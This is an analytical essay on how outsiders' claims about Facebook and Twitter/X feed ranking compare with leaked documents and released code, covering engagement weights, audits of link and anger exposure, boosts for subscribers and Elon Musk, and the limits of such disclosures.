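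### Mother Jones and its lost traffic

Mother Jones, a left-leaning American magazine, based its conclusion on its own losses. In 2019 its editors, Monika Bauerlein and Clara Jeffery, wrote that its Facebook audience had declined sharply, costing it around $600,000 over 18 months (Democracy Now!, 2020). Jeffery later summed up their argument on Twitter, saying that Facebook's changes had hurt legitimate news organisations while boosting right-wing disinformation.

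In October 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Facebook had been preparing a change in late 2017 to reduce political news in the feed. The sources said its policy executives worried that the change would fall too heavily on conservative sites such as the Daily Wire. Engineers then redesigned it so that left-leaning sites like Mother Jones "were affected more than previously planned", and Zuckerberg approved the plans.

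Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020) treats this as confirmation. The article's author, who had run the magazine's social media since 2013, had met Facebook executives several times in late 2017 and early 2018. They told him to expect traffic to fall a bit, without favour to any publisher or class of publisher. He wrote in a memo at the time that the change probably wasn't "the nuclear bomb" everyone had feared. Jeffery now put the loss at $400,000 to $600,000 a year. (The 2019 figure works out at $400,000 a year, the bottom of that range.)

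Mother Jones is very likely right that ranking changes reduced its traffic, and Facebook had publicly warned publishers that this could happen. The magazine's claim that Facebook adjusted a change at the expense of left-leaning sites has some support, but from unnamed insiders rather than a document outsiders can read. Facebook answered that it "did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers". This could be true even if the Journal's account is accurate, because a redesign could shift losses from conservative to progressive sites without anyone singling out Mother Jones.

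"More than previously planned" also doesn't mean that progressive sites lost more reach than conservative ones. For example, if the original plan was to cut conservative sites' reach by 30% and progressive sites' by 10%, and the redesign instead cut both by 20%, progressive sites would have lost more than planned but no more than conservative sites. The Journal's passage gives no percentages, so we can't tell whether the final version cut both equally, still cut conservative sites more, or cut progressive sites more. MSI's known weights don't help, because they contain no term for a publisher's politics, and it isn't clear that the change the Journal described was part of MSI.

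Other publishers' figures show why a fall in one site's traffic is poor evidence of targeting. Breitbart, on the right, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, by the same Comscore figures that show BuzzFeed losing 13%. Slate reported that Facebook was sending it less than a fifth as many readers as a year earlier, but that decline had started in January 2017. Gruen and Townes, in *Facebook Friends?*, compared Facebook referrals to eight nonprofit news organisations in the three months before and after the January 2018 change. Three lost about 30% of these visitors, two lost about 10%, and the other three gained about 2%, 10% and 54%. With this much variation, some left-leaning and some right-leaning sites would have lost a lot of traffic under almost any change.

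Conservatives inferred the opposite. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, saw political videos decline from mid-2017 and told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. Republican leaders took such complaints to Facebook in June 2018.

So the magazine was probably right about the cause of its losses in general. Its claim of a political tilt has partial support, but we can't test how much of the losses any tilt caused. According to the 2020 article, the most telling evidence was that conservative publishers now had the top posts on the site. That argument depended on engagement lists.

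### The CrowdTangle top ten

In July 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, began a Twitter feed of the ten best-performing Facebook link posts. *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021) notes that on most days these came mainly from right-wing commentators and outlets such as Dan Bongino, Ben Shapiro and Fox News. The feed used data from CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned, and ranked link posts from US pages over the previous 24 hours by total likes, comments and shares. The list for 18 August 2021, which Social Media Today reproduces, had Shapiro in first and sixth place, but it also included NPR, two local news outlets and two posts from a site called Love Meow.

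Many readers thought the lists showed what dominated Facebook. Facebook objected that engagement is not the same as reach. That month it published its first "widely viewed content" report, which covered what Americans had seen in their feeds from April to June.

The two quantities are related in a simple way:

engagement = reach × average interactions per person reached

Say a columnist's article reaches one million people and 5% of them interact with it once, for a total of 50,000 interactions. A recipe reaches 20 million people and 0.2% of them interact with it once, for a total of 40,000. The article ranks higher by engagement, although 20 times as many people saw the recipe. Pages with devoted followers will rank higher by engagement than by reach.

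The most-viewed link in Facebook's report belonged to a site that charges people to spend time with former Green Bay Packers football players. It had 87.2 million views, as George Washington University's *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing* describes. YouTube led the domains with 181.3 million, according to NPR's *Facebook reveals most viewed posts to rebut claims it's rife with disinformation*. None of the conservative names familiar from the CrowdTangle lists appeared, Engadget observed. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) added some totals:

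- 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends.
- Fewer than 13% of views were of posts with links.
- The top-viewed news domains accounted for 0.31% of all views, and mainstream media dominated among them.

Pixel Envy's *Facebook's 'Widely Viewed Content' Report Is Really Strange* quotes a tweet in which Roose called Facebook's report "the most labor-intensive effort ever made to dunk on me".

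These figures contradict the claim that right-wing link posts dominated what people saw, because all links together made up less than 13% of views. But the report is weaker evidence about how the reach of right-wing outlets compared with that of other news outlets.

One reason, which The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) points out, is that the top-20 lists ranked content by number of viewers, counting each person only once. A domain that 50 million people each saw once in three months would rank above one that 10 million people saw every day, although the second would have about 18 times as many views. This method favours curiosities that briefly reach many people over outlets with a loyal audience, which the right-wing pages on Roose's lists probably had.

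The 0.31% is also easy to misread because it covers only the news domains that made the list. Facebook's own figure for news in 2018 was about 4% of the feed, more than ten times as much. In a later edition, Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* put the top 20 domains at about 0.6% of views combined and explained that different people rarely see the same content. So a list of the most-viewed items describes a tiny part of the feed, whatever measure it uses. The 57% for family and friends is also weak evidence if it includes articles that friends reshared.

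Facebook also chose what to release. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) reports that the August report was only the first that the company made public. An earlier dataset that Facebook gave to a group of social scientists had accidentally left out about half of US users, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

The lists may have looked so different mainly because Roose's covered only posts with links, rather than because they measured engagement instead of reach. NewsBusters' *Facebook Report Undermines NY Times Attacks on Conservative Content*, from a conservative media-criticism site, reports that 18 of the 20 posts with the highest reach had more than a million engagements, far more than typical posts from the pages on Roose's lists. If that is right, the most-seen posts were also among the most engaged-with, as one would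 expect from a system that ranks by predicted engagement. Roose's numbers were accurate for what they counted, but they couldn't show what dominated the feed. They also couldn't show that the algorithm favoured conservatives, because a page can top such a list simply by having keen followers.

### A smoking page and the weight of a like

One outside group, Pócs, Adamovits and colleagues (2021), did try to infer the relative value of different reactions. They published their study, *Facebook Users' Interactions, Organic Reach, and Engagement in a Smoking Cessation Intervention*, on 21 June 2021, about three months before the leak. They ran a Hungarian Facebook page that helped people to stop smoking, so they knew how many people saw each post, which most outsiders don't. They analysed 1,025 unpaid posts from March 2017 to August 2020.

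For each post, the team divided the number of each type of interaction, such as likes or comments, by the post's reach. They then calculated the rank correlation between each of these rates and reach, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if posts with a higher rate tend to have a larger reach. The correlation was −0.42 for likes, 0.40 for "haha", 0.37 for comments, 0.26 for "love" and 0.16 for "angry". The team hypothesised that likes hurt a post in Facebook's ranking and that other interactions, such as "haha" and comments, helped it.

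The inferred order was correct, since comments and emoji reactions counted for more than likes throughout the period. But Facebook had already revealed part of this order in public statements in 2017 and 2018.

The weights contradict the suggestion that likes reduce a post's reach, because a like added a point. The negative correlation probably came from dividing likes by reach to get a like rate. Suppose 15 loyal followers like everything a page posts. A post that reaches 500 people then has a like rate of 3%, and one that reaches 3,000 has a rate of 0.5%. The rate falls as reach grows, however the algorithm treats likes. Something like this seems to have happened on the Hungarian page, where average reach rose by 147% between 2017 and 2020 and likes per post by only 37%.

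Rare reactions produce the opposite distortion. The page averaged 0.11 angry reactions per post, so at least 89% of its posts had none. A post that more people see has a better chance of getting one. This could create a weak positive correlation even if Facebook ignored the reaction.

Pócs and colleagues also suggested that changes in the correlations from year to year might reflect changes in the algorithm. The leaked weights allow a check:

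| Year | Weight of an emoji reaction (like = 1) | Correlation: like | "Haha" | "Angry" | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | −0.63 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 2018 | 5, later 4 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 2019 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2020 (to August) | 1.5 | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The correlations for "haha" and "angry" were higher in 2020 than in 2017, although Facebook had cut the weight of both by more than two thirds. The correlations evidently didn't track the weights. The study covered a single page with an unusual subject, and the team presented its conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. The study got the order right, but its method couldn't have measured the order properly, so the correct result is little evidence that the method works.

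### Later tests of the 2018 change

Since the leak, researchers have looked for effects of the 2018 change in outside data, with the benefit of hindsight.

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, examined the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local US parties. They had started in the summer of 2020 and noticed a sudden change that they couldn't explain. A changepoint model, which estimates when a series of numbers starts to behave differently, put it near the end of 2018. The shift was unique to Facebook, and Democratic parties posted more often than Republican ones during the period in which they fell behind. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of shares:

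| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

The team matched the date to what the 2021 leak revealed about Facebook's ranking, and said that it couldn't identify the cause directly. The match seems weak to me as evidence for MSI in particular. MSI began in January 2018, and reporters date only one revision of the emoji weights to later that year, which reduced them. Facebook adjusted its ranking so often that a break at almost any time would have been near some change. The midterm elections of November 2018 are another candidate, though it isn't clear why they would have caused a shift only on Facebook. Also, because shares measure engagement, the study doesn't show how many more people saw Republican posts.

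*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) uses the leaked account of MSI to interpret its results. It argues that larger weights on comments and reshares may have led people on both sides to engage with more extreme content, increasing ideological segregation and engagement with low-quality news. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument assumes these weights, so the study can't test them.

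*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) is the most ambitious of these studies and the hardest to interpret. The team collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, then retrieved 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. A language model classified the posts as political or not. The team used the years before January 2018 to forecast what would have happened without the change, and compared the forecast with the actual figures. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years, but the number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast.

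If the number of political posts stayed the same and their share rose by 15.5%, the total number of posts must have been about 13% below the forecast (1 ÷ 1.155 ≈ 0.87), and the missing posts were non-political. Zaman and colleagues infer that Facebook filtered such posts out of people's feeds. But they counted what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed, and a ranking formula can't remove a post from the page that published it. A better reading may be that pages published less non-political material because it no longer reached anyone, which would fit Peretti's complaint about self-care and animals.

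The attribution to MSI is also uncertain. The same method attributes a 9.1% rise in the political share over four years to a June 2016 ranking change, but more than two of those years came after MSI had started. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) defends long study periods because publishers take time to adapt and Facebook often introduces changes gradually. But a long period also includes elections and a pandemic. A rise in the political share of posts published also did not necessarily make the feed more political. In the 2020 election experiments, Facebook's ranked feed contained less political content than a chronological one, as Michigan Public (2023) reported.

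## How did outside claims about Twitter fare when its ranking formula was published?

Twitter published its ranking formula on 31 March 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Outsiders had been auditing its feed for years by then. The formula settled fewer of their claims than one might expect, because most of the audits had measured what users saw, while the formula only determines a post's score.

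### The published weights

Twitter published the weights in a README, a short guide to the neural network that makes the final predictions, and soon replaced them with a second set. *Awesome Twitter Algo* (Brigadir and Boykis, 2023), an annotated guide to the code, reproduces the original weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised ones.

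| Predicted action | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | 75 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | 12 |
| Opening the conversation under the post and liking or replying | 11 | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 11 | 10 |
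| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested", "show less often", muting or blocking the author) | −74 | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −369 |

In the original version, only the larger of the two conversation predictions counted. Twitter's main change was to halve the weight of a reply.

Commentators quote different ratios for replies, partly because of this revision and partly because some compare a reply with a retweet and others with a like. A reply was originally worth 27 retweets or 54 likes, and after the revision it was worth 13.5 retweets or 27 likes. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, used the original weights and wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets. Bekavac and Mayer cite him for a ratio of 27 likes, which is correct only for the revised weights.

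A third set of numbers reversed the formula's order of likes, retweets and replies. Social Media Today reproduced a tweet that gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1. These look like the figures Messing warned about, which came from the settings of a search tool Twitter used to collect candidate posts, not from the ranking formula.

The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much Twitter valued an action. According to Twitter's documentation, as quoted on the hobbyist page *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the score. Under that approach, rarer actions need larger weights. If likes (weight 0.5) and replies (weight 13.5) contributed equally under the revised weights, the average predicted probability of a like must have been 27 times that of a reply. Replies wouldn't dominate the average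 score in that case, though they could dominate the score of a post unusually likely to draw them.

The negative weights matter most for posts that annoy people. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of replying to a post and a 0.3% chance of giving negative feedback. Ignoring other actions, the post scores 0.048 under the original weights (0.01 × 27 − 0.003 × 74) and −0.087 under the revised weights (0.01 × 13.5 − 0.003 × 74). The revision lowered the scores of posts that provoke both replies and negative feedback such as blocks.

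In his Knight First Amendment Institute piece, Narayanan called the formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed. Twitter kept the weights outside the code, so outsiders can't use the code to confirm that the numbers in the README were the ones Twitter was using. Messing saw no sign that the published code was fake, but he introduced the weights with "If we take that at face value".

Outsiders deserve little credit for saying that Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, because the company's own research paper, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), had already described models that predicted likes, retweets and replies. The published weights were new, but none of the audits discussed below had tried to estimate them.

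### The multiplier for paying subscribers

The code did boost posts by authors who paid for Twitter Blue, the company's subscription. It multiplied a post's score by 4 for users who followed the author and by 2 for users who didn't. Messing says people "sort of knew" about a boost because of Musk's announcement of the subscription. According to Narayanan, the Twitter Blue page advertised priority for subscribers' replies but didn't mention their ordinary posts.

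Anyone who had suspected a boost for subscribers was therefore right about the ranking, though a guess about replies needed no inference. How much more reach subscribers got is a separate question. In an invented example, a user's feed has room only for posts that score above 0.10, and the user follows a subscriber who writes three posts:

| Score before | Score after (× 4) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
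| 0.02 | 0.08 | Still not shown |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | Shown instead of left out |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | Shown either way, but higher up |

The multiplier is the same for all three posts, but only the second gains a viewer. If that viewer retweets it, the post can gain many more viewers. A multiplier of 2 to 4 therefore doesn't mean two to four times the reach. Narayanan notes that only Twitter could have measured the actual gain, by running an experiment.

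The subscriber multiplier could also combine with the 0.75 multiplier for posts from outside a user's network. If both applied, a post by a subscriber the user didn't follow would get 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times its original score, while a post by a non-subscriber the user followed would keep its original score. The subscriber's post would rank higher even if the user was somewhat less likely to engage with it.

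### Bandy and Diakopoulos on links and sources

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, ran a sock-puppet audit in the spring of 2020. They sampled 10,000 of the more than 20 million accounts that followed members of the US Congress and sorted the public ones into eight communities, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. From each community they chose the user whose followed accounts overlapped most with those of other members, and created a puppet account that followed nearly all the same accounts.

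Twice a day from 10 April to 11 May, the audit recorded the first 50 posts in each puppet account's ranked and chronological timelines. The puppets never liked or replied to anything, so the ranking it measured was personalised only by the accounts they followed.

| Average over eight puppets | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a link to an outside site | 51% | 18% |
| Posts with text only | 15% | 36% |
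| Different accounts seen during the month | 663 | 1,169 |
| Share of posts from the ten most common accounts | 52% | 24% |

The paper's introduction gives the last pair as 45% and 21%, but the pattern is the same. Later summaries disagree about the links. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ranked timeline *increased* links to outside sites. Bandy and Diakopoulos found the reverse. The mistake may come from another of their results, that the remaining links went to a wider range of sites. The ten most common sites received 56% of the links in the ranked timeline, compared with 64% in the chronological one. *Curating Quality?*, a second paper based on the same kind of test, also found fewer links in the ranked timeline, at roughly half the chronological rate.

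Bandy defended the small sample of eight accounts in Towards Data Science's *How we Audited Twitter's Timeline Curation Algorithm* by pointing out that all eight showed the same effects. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect. If ranking made no difference and each account were equally likely to see more or fewer links, the chance that all eight would see fewer would be 1 in 256. But the agreement doesn't make the average of 18% a good estimate for Twitter as a whole, and individual accounts ranged from 7% to 43%.

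Part of the fall in links came from posts that Twitter recommended from accounts the puppet didn't follow. These made up 55% of the ranked timeline, and only 12% of them had an outside link. For the total to reach 18%, about 25% of the posts from followed accounts must have had one (0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × 25 ≈ 18). That is still only half the chronological rate, so adding recommended posts can't explain the whole fall. The ranked timeline must also have favoured posts without links among those from followed accounts. (This is a rough calculation from averages.)

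The 2023 formula has no weight for opening a link, so posts with links could do badly even if nobody at Twitter wanted to suppress them. A user who leaves to read an article adds nothing to the predicted score unless he or she is also likely to like, retweet or reply. Landian News describes two of the weights as rewarding clicks on links, but the variable names for the original weights, reproduced in BestHub's *An Overview of Twitter's Open‑Source Recommendation System Architecture*, show that they concern clicks into the conversation under a post.

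The published formula ignores link clicks, which makes the audit's finding on links more plausible, but the finding is still untestable. The audit measured exposure in 2020, and the published weights date from 2023, after the company changed owners. Nobody outside the company knows whether the 2020 formula also ignored link clicks.

The audit found that recommended posts made up 55% of its puppets' timelines, close to the half that Twitter reported for the average timeline three years later. The agreement is encouraging but could partly be luck, because the puppets were new accounts, and Messing notes that Twitter searched more widely for posts when an account was new or followed few people.

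### Bartley and co-authors on friends' posts

Bartley and co-authors (2021), in *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter*, also used automated accounts to compare the two timelines. According to Duskin and colleagues, they concluded that the ranked timeline made exposure to posts from the accounts a user follows more unequal. Duskin and colleagues contrast this with Bandy and Diakopoulos, who had found less concentration in the ranked timeline.

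The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of posts. Bandy and Diakopoulos counted every post in the timeline, including the 55% that were recommended. If Twitter had mixed in the recommended posts without changing the balance among followed accounts, the share of the ten most common accounts would have fallen from 52% to about 23% (0.45 × 52%), close to the 24% that the audit measured. The figures in the paper's introduction support the same conclusion, since 0.45 × 45% is about 20%, close to the reported 21%.

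So the puppets may have seen a greater variety of accounts mainly because Twitter added posts from accounts they didn't follow. The audit gives little reason to think that ranking spread attention more evenly among the accounts they did follow. But the calculation can't show that Bartley and co-authors were right, because it assumes that the puppets followed all ten of the most common accounts in the ranked timeline, and because exposure could have become more unequal without changing the top ten's share.

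The released code contains forces in both directions. Ranking by predicted engagement favours friends whose posts draw replies. Another rule lowers the score when one author has several posts in the same feed. Brigadir and Boykis quote it as:

score × (0.75 × 0.5^position + 0.25)

If the count starts at zero, the author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Later posts never keep less than 25%. This rule limits how far one prolific or popular friend can dominate a feed, but it doesn't guarantee that quieter friends appear.

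Which force was stronger depends on the trained models' predictions, and Twitter didn't release those models. The claim by Bartley and co-authors therefore can't be tested, for much the same reasons as the finding on links. But the release does show that the same system could have both favoured a few accounts and promoted variety.

### Milli and co-authors on anger

Milli and co-authors collected their data in February 2023, weeks before the release. Their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, first appeared that May. They recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect about ten posts from each person's ranked timeline and about ten from the chronological one. Participants then answered questions about the posts, such as whether the author was expressing anger and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

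Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Participants said that the ranked political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer these posts to the chronological ones.

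The study was published after the formula, but Milli and co-authors had preregistered their plan and gathered the data before the release, so they couldn't have shaped the measurements to fit the weights. The study's dates also match the release much better than the 2020 audit's do. Comparing the study with the release is still difficult because the study measured exposure, while the release disclosed a formula.

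The formula is compatible with their result. As Brigadir and Boykis observe, the large weight on replies applies whether or not the conversation is friendly. The weight on negative feedback lowers the scores of hostile posts only if people give that feedback. Under the revised weights, a post loses more from negative feedback than it gains from replies only when negative feedback is at least 18% as likely as a reply (13.5 ÷ 74). Under the original weights, the threshold was 36%. Users who enjoy an attack on the other party are unlikely to click "not interested", even if they later say in a survey that they would rather see something else.

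But something other than the weights could have caused the difference. The ranked timeline included posts from accounts users didn't follow, which the chronological one left out. If political posts from those accounts were angrier on average, the ranked timeline could have contained more anger even with a different formula, so the release can't be used to test the finding on anger.

A narrower part of the study held up better. Milli and co-authors distinguished ranking by engagement from ranking by what users say they want, and treated Twitter's system as the first kind. The published formula supports this, since all ten of its predictions concern behaviour and none estimates how a user would answer a survey. However, it was already widely known that Twitter ranked by engagement.

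### Links to competitors

Users had long speculated that Twitter held back posts with YouTube links and favoured links to Spaces, its own audio service. Brigadir and Boykis found no specific reference to either practice in the code, but they did find a filter that could remove posts linking to competitors' sites when the user didn't follow the author.

The filter's existence supports the general suspicion about how Twitter treated competitors. It does not support the claim about YouTube without knowing which sites the filter covered. The filter also removes posts rather than lowering their scores. The more specific rumours still can't be tested.

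### The February 2023 report on Musk's posts

In mid-February 2023, many users, including some who didn't follow Musk, noticed that their ranked feeds were full of his posts. Schiffer and Newton, journalists at the newsletter Platformer, soon published an explanation in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023). Musk had been unhappy that his post about the Super Bowl got about 9 million views while President Biden's got about 29 million. According to their sources, engineers then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. This was called a "power user multiplier" internally, though it reportedly applied only to him.

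A multiplier of that size would easily explain what users saw. The rule against repeated authors cuts a score by at most 75%, so Musk's later posts would still have 250 times their normal score, far above the multiplier of 2 or 4 that subscribers get.

The users were observing Twitter from outside, but Schiffer and Newton relied on people inside the company. Their report is therefore a disclosure, and it supports the users' suspicion to the extent that one trusts the unnamed sources. The code release six weeks later can't settle whether those sources were right. Nobody found a thousandfold multiplier for Musk in the code. The report may have been false, or engineers may have removed the multiplier before the release or stored it with the unpublished settings.

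### The labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans

Within hours of the release, readers found four labels for authors in the code: "author_is_elon", "author_is_power_user", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". Many took the labels as proof that Twitter ranked posts based on who wrote them.

Comments in the code gave a different explanation, that the labels were "used purely for metrics collection" and helped ensure that changes didn't harm one group more than others (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*). Musk claimed that he hadn't known about the labels and said the system "definitely shouldn't be dividing people into Republicans and Democrats". Twitter deleted the code for these statistics about two hours after the release, according to Brigadir and Boykis.

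The released code gives the company's explanation limited support. The labels supplied statistics to the platform Twitter staff used to compare versions of the product in experiments, and the published formula has no term for an author's party or name. Brigadir and Boykis say it is false to assume that the labels directly affected recommendations. If "Twitter gives Republicans extra points" is a claim about the formula, the published version contradicts it. The claim was an interpretation of the disclosure, so it doesn't count as a failed prediction.

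Labels used "purely for metrics" could still have affected what everyone saw without entering a post's score. Suppose engineers test a rule against misinformation and find that it reduces how often users see prominent Republicans by 8% and prominent Democrats by 2%. Managers who want equal effects might decide not to launch it. Messing raised this possibility, noting that conservative accounts tended to share more misinformation. The release doesn't show how much weight managers gave to the party figures.

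Messing thought the label for Musk fitted reports that engineers worried about how their changes would affect Musk's own experience. He added that anyone running a special boost for Musk would want this sort of measurement. The label shows that Twitter tracked how Musk's posts performed, which makes the report by Schiffer and Newton somewhat more believable. But Twitter could have tracked his posts without boosting them.

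The labels also cannot settle claims about a political tilt in what users saw. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues studied feeds from the months between Musk's purchase and the change of name to X in July 2023. They found, as earlier studies had, that the ranked timeline showed right-leaning accounts to wider audiences. A formula without a term for party can produce this pattern, for example if posts from those accounts draw more replies. The finding therefore cannot be tested against the release, even though the two date from the same period.

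### The jump in Musk's engagement in 2024

In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for sudden changes in how well Musk's posts did and found one around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Average views of his posts then rose by about 138%, likes by 187% and retweets by 238%. Other prominent political accounts didn't see increases on the same scale. Graham and Andrejevic suggested that X might have changed its algorithm in Musk's favour.

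The 2023 release can't confirm or refute this claim because it was more than 15 months old by then, and X could have changed its weights and multipliers many times. Even a current formula wouldn't have been enough if X gave particular accounts special treatment outside the formula.

Something besides distribution seems to have contributed to the increase. Views rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and retweets to 3.38 times, so retweets per view rose by about 42% (3.38 ÷ 2.38 = 1.42). Likes per view rose by about 20%. If X had only shown Musk's posts to more people, the extra viewers would probably have been less interested in him on average, and these rates would have stayed level or fallen. The higher rates suggest that his audience became more interested, which isn't surprising given that an assassination attempt on Trump took place the same day and Musk had just entered the campaign.

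More interested followers would also raise the predicted engagement on Musk's posts, and so their reach, even if the formula stayed the same. Comparing Musk with other political accounts helps rule out a general rise in interest in politics, but not a rise in interest in Musk himself, since none of the other accounts belonged to the platform's owner. The jump is well documented, but the 2023 release can't be used to test whether X changed its ranking to produce it.

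## How complete and current are leaked documents and released code?

Twitter's 2023 formula was too old to settle a claim about Musk's posts in 2024. Disclosures can also be incomplete, because a leaker chooses which documents to copy and a company chooses which code to publish. Either kind of disclosure may therefore differ from the system people were using.

### Limits of leaked documents

Haugen, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, chose which documents to copy, and editors then chose which of those to write about. This selection hardly affects what a memo shows about a single ranking weight, but it can badly distort the picture of how managers usually behaved.

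Suppose staff proposed 100 ways to reduce harm, and managers accepted 80 and rejected 20. A leaker alarmed by the rejections copies 15 of them, along with 5 of the acceptances. A journalist who reads these 20 genuine documents would conclude that managers rejected 75% of the proposals, when they actually rejected 20%.

Readers can also mistake a leaked proposal for a decision. If Facebook's abandoned July 2019 proposal to cut several emoji weights had leaked on its own, readers would probably have concluded that Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions more than a year before it did. The plan for the "big levers" experiment on reshares is good evidence of what one team wanted to test, but not of what Facebook launched.

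Staff opinion is also easy to mistake for company policy. The data scientists who wrote that MSI had unhealthy effects were giving their own judgement, and their managers may have disagreed. Anna Stepanov's memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg records what she understood him to have said. The Polish party's claim that its posts had become 80% negative is even less direct. The party's staff made the estimate, two Facebook researchers wrote it down, and the Wall Street Journal reported what they wrote. The note that set the MSI points is much stronger evidence, because the people who wrote it were recording their own decision.

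Even a genuine decision can be out of date by the time it leaks. In October 2021, The Washington Post reported that Facebook had given the "angry" reaction a weight of five points, about a year after the company had cut that weight to zero. The article explained the change, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought the old weight was still in use.

Leaked documents have one big advantage over what companies publish. Their authors were writing for colleagues and so had little reason to mislead the public, although some were presumably trying to persuade their managers.

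### What Twitter left out in 2023

On the day of the 2023 release, Musk said that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", but what Twitter published did not make this possible. The company withheld the trained models, their training data and most of its safety classifiers, which detect things like abuse and spam. Messing called the release "highly redacted", and critics told Robison that it was "completely dishonest" because it left out the data needed to understand the code.

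The missing models matter most. Under the revised weights, a reply had a weight of 13.5, so a post with a 0.1% chance of a reply got 0.0135 points from that term and a post with a 0.3% chance got 0.0405. Outsiders knew the weight but could not tell which probability applied to a given post.

Twitter published the training code for one multilingual abuse classifier, including its eight labels. Bekavac and Mayer found that Twitter withheld the trained model and the data, and redacted the names of some inputs. An outsider could see what kind of model it was but couldn't check which posts it would flag.

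The released code also became outdated quickly. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The public code repository has had only two substantive updates since, in July 2023 and September 2025. If Twitter kept to Musk's pace, it changed the live system roughly 400 to 800 times between those two updates.

### How Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 code

In a November 2026 audit, Bekavac and Mayer of the University of St. Gallen examined how much an outsider can establish from code like this. They studied Twitter's original repository as it stood after the September 2025 update, but not the separate repository that X opened in January 2026, so their findings about missing weights don't apply to the newer one.

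The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code. Reading it from beginning to end would take far too long, and would still miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards instead:

1. They used X's public statements to list components that were live or had recently changed, such as those involving Grok. They treated the statements only as a guide to what to inspect.
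2. They started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and followed its connections to each component.
3. They checked whether the For You feed actually reaches that component, and set it aside if not.
4. They traced each piece of information the component uses back to its source, until they found the source or the trail left the release.
5. They graded the component and recorded every point where the trail ended.

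They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files, and checked each claim themselves against a fixed copy of the code.

| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The 48-hour age limit |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the live numbers | The multiplier for posts from outside the user's network |
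| III. Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | Navi, the model that predicts engagement |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" content |

Grade II is the easiest to misread because the code contains numbers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer's figure of 0.5625 for a reply from outside the viewer's network assumes that both multipliers are at their default of 0.75. If X had set one of them to 0.5 on its own servers, the reply would keep only 0.375 of its score, and the public code would be the same.

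The trail ended at 13 points:

| Grade | What the release lacks |
|---|---|
| II | Live values of the 30 ranking weights; on/off switches for Grok and other components; settings and data for the reputation score |
| III | The Navi model; Phoenix, an alternative ranking model; the services that supply interest-similarity scores; the prompts and model behind Grok's labels; the identifiers of Grok's topics; the contents of the evergreen video index |
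| IV | Definitions of Grok's labels; the source of the evergreen table; the source of the gold, grey and legacy verification marks; the video product behind a carousel in the feed |

The missing weights are the most important gap for anyone who wants to know what X rewards. All 30 are set to 0.0 in the code. These can't be the live values, since every post would then score zero. The code does limit the range of each weight. For example, the weight for reporting a post can't be above zero. But 22 of the 30 can be anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader can't tell whether X rewards or penalises those actions.

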